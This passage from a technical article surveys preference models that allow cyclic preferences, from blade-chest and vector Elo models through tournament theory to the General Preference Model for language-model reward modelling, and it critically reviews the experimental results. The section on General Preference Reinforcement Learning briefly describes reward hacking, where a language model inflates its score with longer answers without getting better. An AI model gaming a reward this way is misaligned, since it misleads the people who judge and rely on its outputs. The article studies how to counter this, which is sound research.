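$$\lVert b_{\text{blade}} - a_{\text{chest}} \rVert^2 - \lVert a_{\text{blade}} - b_{\text{chest}} \rVert^2$$

Multiplying out the squares gives twice the original products, plus terms that each depend on only one player. The scores $\gamma$ can absorb those terms, so the two versions can represent the same preferences. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) proposes a more general formula that also learns how to combine the coordinates. This may help with fitting, but a change of coordinates turns the formula back into the blade-chest formula with separate scores, so it can't represent any new preferences.

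Balduzzi and colleagues write the same idea as an extension of the Elo chess ratings. Each option has a rating $r_i$ and a vector $c_i$ with an even number of coordinates, and

$$s_{ij} = r_i - r_j + c_i^{\top}\, \Omega\, c_j$$

Here $\Omega$ is zero except for blocks $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ along the diagonal, each of which rotates two coordinates by 90 degrees. If those coordinates are $(x_i, y_i)$ for option $i$, the block adds $x_i y_j - y_i x_j$ to the score, which is the blade-chest product with $x$ as the blade and $y$ as the chest. Fishburn's utility function for gambles has the same skew-symmetric form, with the probabilities of the payoffs as coordinates.

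Two more coordinates can replace the separate ratings. If option $i$ has the coordinates $(r_i, 1)$, the formula gives $r_i \times 1 - 1 \times r_j = r_i - r_j$. The Bradley–Terry model is therefore a special case of the two-coordinate vector model.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested a rating plus two coordinates on eight Go programs, three of which had beaten each other in a cycle. Two of those three were versions of AlphaGo, one using only its value network and the other only its policy network, and the third was Zen.

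| Pair | Actual win rate | Elo | Rating plus two coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network over policy network | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy network over Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen over value network | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo gets two of the three winners wrong, while the vector model gets all three right. A close fit is unsurprising, though, because the vector model uses three numbers for each of eight programs to fit only 28 pairs.

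### Any table, with enough coordinates

With enough coordinates, a vector model can match every preference probability in any finite matrix, provided that none is exactly 0 or 1 (which would make the preference score infinite). The proof uses a standard result called the real Schur decomposition. We can write any skew-symmetric matrix $S$ of preference scores as

$$S = Q \Lambda Q^{\top}, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_k \lambda_k \big(u_{ik} v_{jk} - v_{ik} u_{jk}\big)$$

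The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length one. Except for any that contribute nothing, they come in pairs $u_k$ and $v_k$, and each pair has a positive strength $\lambda_k$. Each term of the sum is the rotation formula for two coordinates, so the model reproduces the whole table if we give option $i$ the coordinates $\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,u_{ik}$ and $\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,v_{ik}$ for every $k$.

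Matching a table exactly takes at most $n$ coordinates per option for $n$ options, or $n-1$ if $n$ is odd, because the coordinates come in pairs and each pair accounts for two columns of the table. Nearly all tables need this many. For ten responses, the model would then use 100 numbers to describe 45 probabilities, so it saves nothing. Vector models are only useful for learning if a few coordinates per option approximate the table closely enough.

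Condorcet's cycle needs just two. Every step has a preference score of log 2, and the decomposition has a single pair with $\lambda = \sqrt{3}\log 2 \approx 1.20$:

| Option | $x$ | $y$ | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 0 | 0° |
| B | −0.45 | 0.77 | 120° |
| C | −0.45 | −0.77 | 240° |

For A over B, the formula gives $0.89 \times 0.77 - 0 \times (-0.45) \approx 0.69$, which is log 2, and the other two steps have the same score. Longer vectors make the cycle stronger. With a length of 2, each step has a score of 3.46 and a probability of 97%, well above the two-thirds limit for a mixture of consistent rankings.

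If a table needs many coordinates, keeping only the pair with the largest $\lambda$ gives the closest two-coordinate approximation in squared error, but its scores can have the wrong signs. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) proves that this approximation doesn't always preserve a consistent order. In rare cases, a table with no cycles splits into two parts that both contain cycles, so keeping either part alone would create cycles that aren't in the data.

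The rating-plus-vector model has a similar problem. Balduzzi and colleagues set each option's rating to its average preference score, so one lopsided win can raise an option's rating above that of another option that beats it. Bertrand and colleagues decompose the whole table of log-odds instead of fixing the ratings in advance, but the approximation can still change the order.

### Two coordinates and a circle

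With two coordinates, the preference score has a simple geometric meaning:

$$s_{ij} = x_i y_j - y_i x_j = \lvert h_i \rvert\, \lvert h_j \rvert \sin \theta_{ij}$$

Here $h_i$ is option $i$'s vector and $\theta_{ij}$ is the anticlockwise angle from $h_i$ to $h_j$. Each option beats every option whose vector is less than 180 degrees anticlockwise from its own. If A, B and C have vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because in each pair the loser's vector is 120 degrees anticlockwise from the winner's.

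If all the vectors point into the same half of the plane, there are no cycles. Suppose every $y$ is positive. Then

$$s_{ij} = y_i y_j \left(\frac{x_i}{y_i} - \frac{x_j}{y_j}\right)$$

The ratio $x/y$ ranks the options, and $y$ controls how decisive an option's comparisons are. The model can therefore represent consistent preferences that don't fit Bradley–Terry. Three options never need more than two coordinates, so the model can match the example in which Bradley–Terry put red ahead of blue, if we change red's certain win over green to a 99% chance. This means a vector model can predict better than Bradley–Terry even when the preferences contain no cycles.

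Two coordinates are not enough when a fourth option D beats all three members of a cycle. The vectors for A, B and C, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, add up to zero. The preference score is linear in each vector, so D's scores against A, B and C also add up to zero and can't all be positive.

The same argument works for any cycle of three, whatever the angles and lengths. Any three vectors in a plane satisfy

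$$s_{BC}\,h_A + s_{CA}\,h_B + s_{AB}\,h_C = 0$$

Comparing D with both sides gives

$$s_{BC}\,s_{DA} + s_{CA}\,s_{DB} + s_{AB}\,s_{DC} = 0$$

In a cycle, $s_{AB}$, $s_{BC}$ and $s_{CA}$ are all positive, so $s_{DA}$, $s_{DB}$ and $s_{DC}$ can't all be positive or all be negative. This means D can't beat all three or lose to all three.

This is a serious limitation for comparing chatbot responses. If three good answers form a cycle, people will still prefer any of them to a page of gibberish, and a model with two coordinates can't represent both the cycle and that preference. Adding a separate rating, or two more coordinates, lets the model rate the gibberish low while the original two coordinates represent the cycle.

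### Exactly which tournaments fit in two coordinates

In *A Theory of Tournament Representations*, Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021) prove that two coordinates can represent a tournament exactly when it is locally transitive, which means that no option beats every member of a cycle or loses to every member of one. To represent a tournament, a model only has to pick the right winner of each pair.

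One direction follows from the circle, because the options that $i$ beats all lie within one half-circle, so their angles put them in a consistent order. The same is true of the options that beat $i$.

The other direction uses what Rajkumar and colleagues call flipping, which replaces an option's vector with its negative. This reverses the results of all the option's comparisons without adding coordinates. To represent a locally transitive tournament, we pick any option $i$, divide the options into those $i$ beats and the rest, including $i$, and reverse every result between the two groups. This breaks every cycle of three, because local transitivity ensures that the members of a cycle are never all in the same group. It also creates no new cycles, because that would require an option that beats or loses to a whole cycle, which local transitivity also rules out. The result is an ordinary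 ranking, which the coordinates $(r_i, 1)$ can represent. Flipping the vectors of the options that $i$ beats then restores the original tournament.

For example, if A beats B and C, and B beats C, then flipping B creates a cycle in which B beats A, A beats C and C beats B.

*Extremal number of arborescences* (2024) gives a quick test for local transitivity. The test uses a table of pairwise results for each set of four options, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on the diagonal. The table's determinant is 9 if three of the options form a cycle and the fourth either beats all three or loses to all three, and 1 otherwise. A tournament is locally transitive if every such determinant is 1.

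A random tournament is unlikely to pass this test when there are many options. Of the $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ tournaments on $n$ labelled options, $(n-1)!\,2^{n-1}$ are locally transitive. That is three quarters of them for four options, but about five in a million for ten.

Real preferences are locally transitive much more often. Rajkumar and colleagues checked 114 tournaments with between 5 and 23 options, from data that included election candidates, sushi and cars, and found that 76 were locally transitive. But any tournament without cycles is also locally transitive, and they don't report how many of the 76 had no cycles and so could be ranked correctly with a single score per option. The other 38 need at least four coordinates, because two are not enough and a third adds nothing. For those with at most nine options, they also found an upper limit on the number needed, which was always four or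 six.

### How many coordinates the hardest cases need

Rajkumar and colleagues prove that representing every tournament on $n$ options takes at least $\sqrt{n}$ coordinates. Their hardest examples are balanced tournaments, in which every option beats the same number of others and the number of options beaten by both members of a pair is the same for every pair. The smallest is the cycle of three. Two coordinates can't represent a cycle of three plus an option that beats all three, and four can't represent a balanced tournament of 11 plus an option that beats all 11. Rajkumar and colleagues suspect that seven options would be enough to rule out four coordinates, but they have not proved it.

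The true worst case is well above $\sqrt{n}$, as a counting argument shows. With $d$ coordinates, the model has $nd$ numbers to adjust, and each preference score is a quadratic polynomial in those numbers. A theorem by Warren, which Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sign rank versus VC dimension*, use for a related problem, limits how many patterns of positive and negative signs such polynomials can produce. Here the limit is

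$$\left(\frac{4e(n-1)}{d}\right)^{nd}$$

This is less than the number of tournaments unless $d$ is at least about $n/15$. Since $n$ coordinates are always enough, the number needed in the worst case grows in proportion to $n$.

Alon and colleagues study tables of plus and minus signs in which the rows and columns are separate lists. They note that almost all large tables of this kind need many coordinates, but that nobody had found a specific $n \times n$ table that provably needed many more than $\sqrt{n}$.

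Allowing a preference model to get some pairs wrong can greatly reduce the number of coordinates it needs, but this depends on the table. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (Bindua, Hatami and colleagues, 2026) finds this when each row can use a different vector for each mix of columns, and that vector can be wrong about a fixed share of the mix. For one well-known table, the Hadamard matrix, the requirement falls from at least $\sqrt{n}$ coordinates to fewer than any fixed power of $n$, once $n$ is large enough. But a random table still needs on the order of $n/\log^2 n$. The same is true of some tournaments, because we can split the options into two halves and let the results between the halves follow any table.

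Real preferences are not random, however, and Rajkumar and colleagues also give an upper limit that is low when most results agree with some ranking. For any order of the options, if $\mu$ of them beat at least one option placed above them, $2(\mu+1)$ coordinates are enough. Two coordinates represent the order, and each of these $\mu$ options gets two more to represent its wins over higher-placed options. In those two coordinates, the option has the vector $(c, 0)$ for some large $c$, the higher-placed options it beats have $(0, 1)$, and all others have $(0, 0)$. This adds $c$ to the option's score against the higher-placed options it beats and does not change any other comparison.

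The limit depends on how many options cause upsets, not on the number of upsets. Suppose five options have a consistent ranking, and a sixth beats the top three but loses to the bottom two. Placing the sixth option first gives two upsets by two different options, so the limit is six coordinates. Placing it last gives three upsets, but that one option causes them all, so four coordinates are enough. Rajkumar and colleagues also allow flips before counting upsets. Reversing all of the sixth option's results puts it between the third and fourth options, which leaves no upsets, so two coordinates are enough.

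### Fitting the vectors

We usually fit a model by searching for the parameters that make the observed choices most likely. The search is easiest if the log-likelihood is concave, meaning that its graph never falls below the straight line between any two of its points. Every local maximum is then also a global maximum. The Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is concave in the options' scores. Makhijani and Ugander prove that no model that computes preferences from one vector per option can both have a concave log-likelihood and represent a cycle.

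A short version of the proof averages the vectors in a cycle. Let $f(a,b)$ be the probability that the option with vector $a$ beats the option with vector $b$, and let $m$ be the average of the vectors $A$, $B$ and $C$. The average of the pairs $(A,B)$, $(B,C)$ and $(C,A)$ is $(m,m)$. If $\log f$ is concave, then

$$\log f(m,m) \ge \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\log f(A,B) + \log f(B,C) + \log f(C,A)\big] > \log \tfrac{1}{2}$$

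The last step holds because every probability in the cycle is above one half. But $f(m,m)$ is the probability that an option beats an identical one, which must be exactly one half, so $\log f$ can't be concave.

When the model is fitted to Condorcet's cycle, turning all three vectors by the same angle changes no predictions, so vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees fit exactly as well as vectors at 180, 300 and 60 degrees. Halfway between the two settings, every vector is zero, so the model predicts 50% for every pair and fits worse than at either setting. The slope is also zero there, so training that starts at that point never changes the vectors.

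In practice, researchers start from several random settings and keep the best result. Makhijani and Ugander fitted each of their models five times and always reached nearly the same likelihood, so false peaks were not a serious problem on their data. The theorem also matters less when a neural network computes the scores from text, because then even a Bradley–Terry reward model's log-likelihood is generally not concave in the network's weights.

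*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) gets around the theorem for a fixed list of options by fitting the table of preference scores directly instead of fitting a vector for each option. The log-likelihood is concave in the entries of the table, because each pair has its own entry and averaging entries never compares an option with itself. The method also limits the sum of the table's singular values, which is roughly the sum of the strengths $\lambda_k$ in its decomposition. This limit favours tables that a few coordinates describe well, and it leaves only one peak to find.

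Lee and Chen also prove a bound on this method's error. Suppose $d$ coordinates describe the true table, its scores are not extreme, and each option appears in about $m$ comparisons spread evenly over its rivals. The average squared error in the probabilities is at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. A table with eight coordinates therefore needs four times as many comparisons per option to get the same guarantee as a table with two.

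With one comparison per pair, the worst-case error therefore shrinks as the number of options $n$ grows, even when the preferences contain cycles. Shah and colleagues showed that weak and moderate stochastic transitivity don't guarantee this. Each option needs at least about $\log n$ comparisons, but in reward modelling most responses appear in only one.

### Turning two-coordinate preferences into a ranking

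Even if a model represents cycles, people may still want a single ranking, for example to publish a leaderboard. A natural choice is the order that makes the modelled preferences most likely, which is the order with the highest total when we add up the preference score of every option over each option below it. In general, finding this order is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large table. Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, give a fast, exact method for two-coordinate models:

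1. Add up the options' vectors and reverse the result to get a closing vector.
2. Sort all the vectors by angle, including the closing vector.
3. Go round anticlockwise from the closing vector and list the options in the order they appear.

The method works because the vectors, drawn end to end and followed by the closing vector, form a polygon, and the total score of an order is twice the polygon's signed area. Sorting the sides by angle makes the polygon convex, which gives the largest possible area.

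Here is their example, with the vectors scaled down by a factor of five to give realistic scores:

| Option | Vector | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, −0.6) | 323° |
| B | (0.2, 0.6) | 72° |
| C | (−0.6, −0.8) | 233° |
| D | (0, 0.4) | 90° |

The closing vector is (−0.4, 0.4), at 135 degrees, so the best order is C, A, B, D, with a total score of 1.56. The order A, B, D, C agrees with five of the six majority preferences, one more than the best order, but its total is only 0.44. It reverses only the strongest preference, C over A (73%). The best order reverses two weak ones, B over C (55%) and D over C (56%).

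The method finds the best ranking for vectors that have already been fitted. Liu, Chen and Yan tested it on 3,600 tables in which a language model had judged seven AI systems on five questions. About 35% of the tables contained a cycle, although with so few questions many of these cycles are probably noise. On average, the best two-coordinate approximation accounted for 89% of the sum of squared preference scores. But that approximation contained a cycle for only 103 of the 1,249 tables that had one, so two coordinates mostly captured a ranking.

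On tables with cycles, the new method lost 44% less of the achievable total score than ranking by average preference score. Across all the tables, counting how many rivals each system beat did very slightly better than the new method.

### Human preferences compared with games and sport

Makhijani and Ugander counted how many sets of three options formed a cycle in several datasets. In seven elections, 29 of the 1,757 sets of three candidates formed a cycle (1.7%), and 18 of those 29 came from one election. Among 100 jokes, 90 of 161,700 sets formed a cycle (0.06%). Among the characters in the fighting game *Super Street Fighter IV*, 476 of 6,545 did (7.3%). If a coin toss decided every comparison, an average of 25% of sets would form a cycle.

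They then compared three models that can represent cycles, using three numbers per option in each. The models were an extension of Bradley–Terry, blade-chest, and their own model, in which an option wins if it is ahead on at least two of three noisy attributes. Their model's error on the jokes was 32% lower than blade-chest's, but the three models performed similarly on most of the other datasets. They didn't include ordinary Bradley–Terry, so the comparison doesn't show how much allowing cycles improved the predictions.

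Duan and colleagues and Lee and Chen did compare their models with Bradley–Terry. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices or matches that each model predicted correctly. The first five rows come from Duan and colleagues and the last two from Lee and Chen:

| Dataset | Bradley–Terry | Model that allows cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi, 10 kinds | 65.49 | 65.51 |
| Sushi, 100 kinds | 65.82 | 65.93 |
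| Jokes | 62.36 | 62.43 |
| Election | 65.31 | 65.35 |
| *Street Fighter* | 53.29 | 53.55 |
| *StarCraft II* | 71.3 | 76.6 |
| Tennis | 65.8 | 65.2 |

For human preferences, the gains are at most about a tenth of a percentage point. Duan and colleagues report margins of error between 0.2 and 0.8 points for these datasets and *Street Fighter*, so chance could explain all the gains on them. The jokes dataset had hundreds of thousands of comparisons between only 100 options, so accuracy probably improved little there because there were very few cycles to find, not because there was too little data.

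However, accuracy can hide some mistakes. In an invented example by Duan and colleagues, a model with a single ranking gets two of eight pairs wrong, but its accuracy is only two percentage points lower because those pairs are rarely compared. A developer who cares about those pairs would need to check them separately.

*StarCraft II* is the one clear success. Lee and Chen attribute it to the game's design, in which players choose between many kinds of units, each strong against some and weak against others. Professional tennis players need to be good at everything because opponents quickly exploit any weakness, which makes cycles less likely. Lee and Chen also report that 70% of the sets of three *StarCraft* players violated transitivity in their fitted model. Transitivity here is a strict condition on the sizes of the probabilities, and most of these sets can't be cycles, because cycles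 make up at most about a quarter of the sets of three in a large tournament.

Tang and colleagues found that a vector model predicted *StarCraft* outcomes slightly worse than Elo. They updated the ratings after each game, while Lee and Chen fitted all their training matches together and tuned the table's complexity on separate matches. Only a small fraction of the possible pairs ever played each other, so that tuning may explain why the findings differed.

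All these models learn vectors for a fixed list of players, jokes or candidates. Chatbot responses are nearly all new, so a model has to compute their vectors from the text, as the General Preference Model does.

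## The General Preference Model: vector comparison in a language model

Zhang and colleagues built the General Preference Model by adding two small components to an existing language model.

### From text to a preference score

The language model reads a prompt $x$ followed by one response. An added component, the embedding head, turns the model's final internal state into a vector with an even number of coordinates (between two and eight in the main experiments) and rescales it to length one. A second added component, the scale gate, uses only the prompt to give each pair of coordinates a nonnegative weight $\lambda_l(x)$.

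If the $l$-th pair of coordinates is $(a_{il}, b_{il})$ for response $i$, the preference score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_l \lambda_l(x)\,\big(a_{il}\, b_{jl} - b_{il}\, a_{jl}\big)$$

Each term is the rotation formula that Balduzzi and colleagues used for games. The constant $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1, scales the preference score. Because the vectors have length one, the score can't exceed the largest weight divided by $\beta$. If the largest weight is 1, the limit is 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.995%, so the limit matters little.

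Training minimises $-\log \sigma(s_{wl})$ for each comparison, where $w$ is the chosen response and $l$ the rejected one. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a different preference score. If the data include the share of people who chose each response, the loss can use those shares instead of a single winner.

Comparing $K$ responses takes $K$ passes through the language model, one per response, plus a little arithmetic for each pair. A model that reads both responses together needs a pass for every pair, so eight responses take 28 passes instead of eight. Computing the vectors separately also prevents the order of the two responses from affecting the prediction.

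### What the expressiveness theorem covers

Zhang and colleagues call the model fully expressive because they prove that suitable vectors can reproduce any table of preference scores. For $n$ responses, the proof uses vectors made of $n$ pairs of coordinates. In response $i$'s vector, the first coordinate is 1 in pair $i$ and 0 in every other pair. The second coordinate of pair $l$ is half the preference score of response $l$ over response $i$. Comparing A with B then produces half of their table entry twice, and the two halves add up to the full score.

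The proof therefore copies the table into the vectors, which get longer with every new response. But a trained model's vectors have a fixed number of coordinates, however many responses it compares. As the previous section explained, most tables of ten responses need ten coordinates for an exact match, and a language model can give more than ten different answers to a prompt.

A second theorem by Zhang and colleagues is closer to the model they train. For even $n$, it shows that a table of $n$ responses can be decomposed into a unit vector of $n$ coordinates for each response and a weight for each pair of coordinates. A model with eight coordinates could therefore match any table of up to eight responses, if the embedding head and the scale gate produced exactly the right numbers. Neither theorem guarantees that the head and gate can compute those numbers from the text, or that training will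 find them.

### Does the model contain Bradley–Terry?

Zhang and colleagues present Bradley–Terry as a special case with the vectors $(r_i, 1)$, where $r_i$ is the response's score. But these vectors have different lengths, and the trained model rescales every vector to length one. After rescaling, vectors with two coordinates can differ only in angle.

Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C. Let $\alpha$ be the angle from A's vector to B's, $\gamma$ the angle from B's to C's, and $\Lambda = \lambda/\beta$. Then

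$$\begin{aligned}
s_{AC} = \Lambda \sin(\alpha + \gamma) &= \Lambda(\sin\alpha \cos\gamma + \cos\alpha \sin\gamma) \\
&< \Lambda \sin\alpha + \Lambda\sin\gamma = s_{AB} + s_{BC}
\end{aligned}$$

Bradley–Terry requires the two sides to be equal, so a model with two unit-length coordinates can only approximate it. The approximation is good when the angles are small. For example, if 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the two-coordinate model with $\Lambda = 10$ predicts that 89.9% prefer A to C, compared with 90% for Bradley–Terry.

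With four coordinates, the match can be exact. Response $i$ gets the vector $(p_i, c, q_i, 0)$, where $p_i$ is proportional to its Bradley–Terry score, $c$ is the same for every response, and $q_i$ makes the vector's length one. The first pair of coordinates contributes $\Lambda c(p_i - p_j)$, a difference between two scores. The second pair contributes nothing because its last coordinate is always zero. This works as long as the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\Lambda$, so in practice unit length hardly restricts the model's ability to represent an ordinary ranking.

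### A test on constructed cycles

To test whether the model could learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues built them from UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot responses with separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to the same prompt that would form a cycle if different pairs were compared on different criteria. In their example, A is rated higher than B for honesty, B higher than C for helpfulness, and C higher than A for honesty. They labelled A as preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

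They made four datasets, each with 216 to 363 examples and a different combination of three of the four criteria. They then trained a General Preference Model and a Bradley–Terry reward model on each dataset for 50 passes. Both models started from Gemma-2B-it, a language model with about two billion parameters.

| Criteria in the cycle | Bradley–Terry accuracy | General Preference Model accuracy |
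|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues say the Bradley–Terry model behaves like a random guess, but three of its four results are close to 66.7%, the most any reward model can achieve on cycles of three. The Bradley–Terry model's low accuracy follows from how they built the test. The vector model's perfect accuracy is more informative, because the theorems do not guarantee that training will produce the right vectors.

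The test does not show that the model recognises cycles in new material. Zhang and colleagues tested it on different comparison pairs from those used in training, but the pairs came from the same dataset, so the prompts were familiar. A model with two billion parameters could easily have memorised a few hundred examples in 50 passes.

The cycles also aren't evidence about human preferences, because GPT-4 produced the ratings, according to SourcePulse's *UltraFeedback by OpenBMB*. However, *General Preference Modeling with Preference Representations for Aligning Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, calls the labels "human-provided".

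Cycles of this kind are also easy to make. In the example above, honesty ranks the responses C, A, B. If helpfulness favours B over C, using helpfulness for that comparison and honesty for the other two creates a cycle. Switching criteria could even produce contradictory labels for a single pair, with A preferred to B for honesty and B preferred to A for helpfulness. The cycle comes from changing the criterion between comparisons, since no single criterion produces one, and neither does the total of the ratings. A reward model given the criterion for each comparison could get every label right with an ordinary ranking for each criterion.

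Zhang and colleagues respond to this concern with two examples that they say contain cycles even though the criteria stay the same. One prompt asks about the history of the Mississippi Arts Center:

| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 17 |

They argue that A is better than B because it is more accurate, that some evaluators would prefer B to C because B discusses the right institution, and that others would prefer C to A because C is more thorough. Each comparison still rests on a different reason, and possibly on different evaluators. C is the clear winner by the ratings, with the highest total. It beats B on three of the four criteria, and beats A on two while losing on one. The second example, about a school cooking competition, also has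 no cycle in the totals or in the number of criteria won.

People's preferences could still form such cycles if different criteria stood out to them in different pairs, as Tversky's participants seemed to ignore small differences in the chance of winning. To find out, researchers would have to ask people the same question about each pair of the three responses.

### Ordinary comparisons on RewardBench

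RewardBench tests whether a preference model picks the better of two responses to a prompt. It covers ordinary chat, harder chat questions with subtle differences or tricks, safety, and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on about 80,000 comparisons and report the average accuracy over the four categories:

| Coordinates per response | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
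|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bradley–Terry) | 74.85% | 90.56% |
| 2 | 80.33% | 91.37% |
| 4 | 80.43% | 91.60% |
| 6 | 82.29% | 91.86% |
| 8 | 81.00% | 91.90% |

The gain was 7.44 percentage points for the best vector model on the smaller base and 1.34 on the larger one. On the smaller base, it came mostly from the two chat categories, where accuracy rose by about 12 points in each. Accuracy on safety was slightly lower than for Bradley–Terry. On the larger base, Bradley–Terry had the best accuracy on reasoning.

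The model's ability to represent cycles can't directly explain these gains. Each test item has one better and one worse response, so a reward model could in principle get every item right. That ability might still have helped during training, for example if the training comparisons conflicted in ways that single scores couldn't fit.

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions without the scale gate or without unit-length vectors. With two coordinates, unit length and no gate, each response's vector amounts to a single angle, so the model describes each response with one number, as Bradley–Terry does. This version still averaged 80.39% on the smaller base model, 5.5 points above Bradley–Terry. Removing the unit-length requirement as well gave 80.98%. So most of the improvement does not depend on the gate, on fixing the length or on having many coordinates.

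One possible explanation is the scale of the preference score. Zhang and colleagues divide the score by a constant, $\beta = 0.1$, which they chose using validation data. The Bradley–Terry loss they give has no such constant. Dividing by $\beta$ multiplies the score by ten, which changes how strongly each comparison affects the network. Tuning a similar constant for the Bradley–Terry model would test this explanation.

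The Bradley–Terry result on the smaller base also changed a lot between versions of the paper. In the 2024 version, Bradley–Terry accuracy was 68.9%, against 74.5% for the best vector model. In the later version it was about six points higher, a rise larger than the earlier gap between the two types of model. The later experiments used a decontaminated version of the training data, and other details may have changed too. On the newer RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues found almost no difference between the two types of model.

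Adding many more coordinates doesn't make ordinary comparisons easy either. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trained five copies of a simplified model with 16 coordinates and a single learned weight for all prompts. On held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, the copies agreed with the reference labels 74.1% to 75.2% of the time. Averaging their predictions raised agreement only to 75.7%.

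### Training a chatbot on the preference scores

Zhang and colleagues also propose General Preference Optimization (GPO), a method for training a chatbot with their model. In each round, the language model writes several responses to a prompt. The preference model compares them, and each response gets the average of its preference scores against the group. Training then makes responses with high averages more likely. An earlier method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), works the same way but averages probabilities of winning instead of preference scores.

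Both methods reduce the comparisons to one number per response, but this number depends on the other responses in the group. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A gets a high average when B is common, but once A becomes common, C does well. Zhang and colleagues prove that if training succeeds perfectly in every round, the average of the language models from all rounds approaches a mixture that no alternative beats on average preference score. Their experiments ran for three rounds and tested each round's model separately, so this guarantee doesn't apply to the results.

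They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another language model compares a chatbot's answers with reference answers to 805 prompts. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for this. These are the results after three rounds, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge:

| Preference model and method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
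|---|---|---|---|
| 2B Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 42.12% | 40.01% | 2,136 |
| 2B vector model, SPPO | 45.61% | 36.06% | 2,498 |
| 2B Bradley–Terry, GPO | 44.20% | 42.21% | 2,151 |
| 2B vector model, GPO | 48.25% | 37.74% | 2,582 |
| 8B Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 40.92% | 42.55% | 1,948 |
| 8B vector model, SPPO | 41.64% | 39.45% | 2,385 |
| 8B Bradley–Terry, GPO | 38.56% | 40.37% | 1,969 |
| 8B vector model, GPO | 41.54% | 38.98% | 3,249 |

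Training with the vector model gave a higher ordinary win rate than Bradley–Terry training in all 12 combinations of size, method and round, but a lower length-controlled win rate in ten of them. By the third round, it produced answers 17% to 65% longer, so much of its advantage on the ordinary win rate probably came from length.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vector model may better capture the value of comprehensive answers that are helpful, detailed and well written. If so, the length control penalises a real improvement. But after one round of training that adjusted for length, the length-controlled win rates were nearly identical, at 45.55% for the vector model and 45.51% for Bradley–Terry.

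The results were mixed on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten. The language model with the longest answers in the table scored 7.54, compared with 8.26 for its Bradley–Terry counterpart and 8.03 before this training.

None of these results measures human preferences directly. The Hugging Face page for one of the trained models, *GPO-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-GPM-2B*, lists all the responses used in training as synthetic, and language models also served as the judges on both benchmarks.

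### A separate advantage for each pair of coordinates

In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of preference model but get much better length-controlled results. They argue that a single reward encourages reward hacking, in which a language model raises its score without giving better answers, for example by writing more. To counter this, they keep the pairs of coordinates separate for longer during training.

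They build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each response a reward. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the response more or less likely.

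Umer and colleagues sample eight responses and calculate an advantage for each pair of coordinates:

1. For each pair of coordinates, average the response's scores against the other seven.
2. Subtract the group's mean for that pair of coordinates and divide by its standard deviation.
3. Add up the results to get the response's overall advantage.

The second step stops one pair of coordinates from dominating just because its numbers are larger. Suppose three responses average 0.20, 0.10 and −0.30 on one pair of coordinates, and −0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 on another. If we add each response's two averages, the first response scores highest, with 0.18 against 0.11 for the second. If we rescale the averages before adding them, the second response scores highest, with 1.17 against −0.49 for the first.

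This protects against an exaggerated preference for length, but it also gives a trivial difference as much influence as a large one. Training may then favour a response that does worse according to the preference model itself.

A controller also tracks how much the responses vary on each pair of coordinates. If most of the variation shifts to one pair, the controller reduces that pair's weight and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the original language model.

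With an eight-billion-parameter preference model and six coordinates, the method achieved a length-controlled win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.92% for GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Its answers were also shorter, with an average length of 1,600 against 1,893. It did better than GRPO on the other three benchmarks as well, including MT-Bench (8.33 against 7.69). Umer and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time:

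| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with Bradley–Terry | 41.92% | 1,893 |
| 2 coordinates | 44.21% | 1,738 |
| 4 coordinates | 51.86% | 1,671 |
| 6 coordinates (full method) | 56.51% | 1,600 |
| 8 coordinates | 56.18% | 1,612 |
| 12 coordinates | 55.74% | 1,648 |
| 6 coordinates, one shared rescaling | 52.34% | 2,104 |
| 6 coordinates, no controller | 52.84% | 1,742 |

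Rescaling all the coordinates together lowered the ordinary win rate only slightly, from 48.33% to 47.86%, but made answers much longer. Separate rescaling therefore seems to help mostly by controlling length. The controller mattered more as training continued. After five passes through the prompts, the length-controlled win rate was 56.47% with the controller and 47.82% without it.

### Did representing cycles help?

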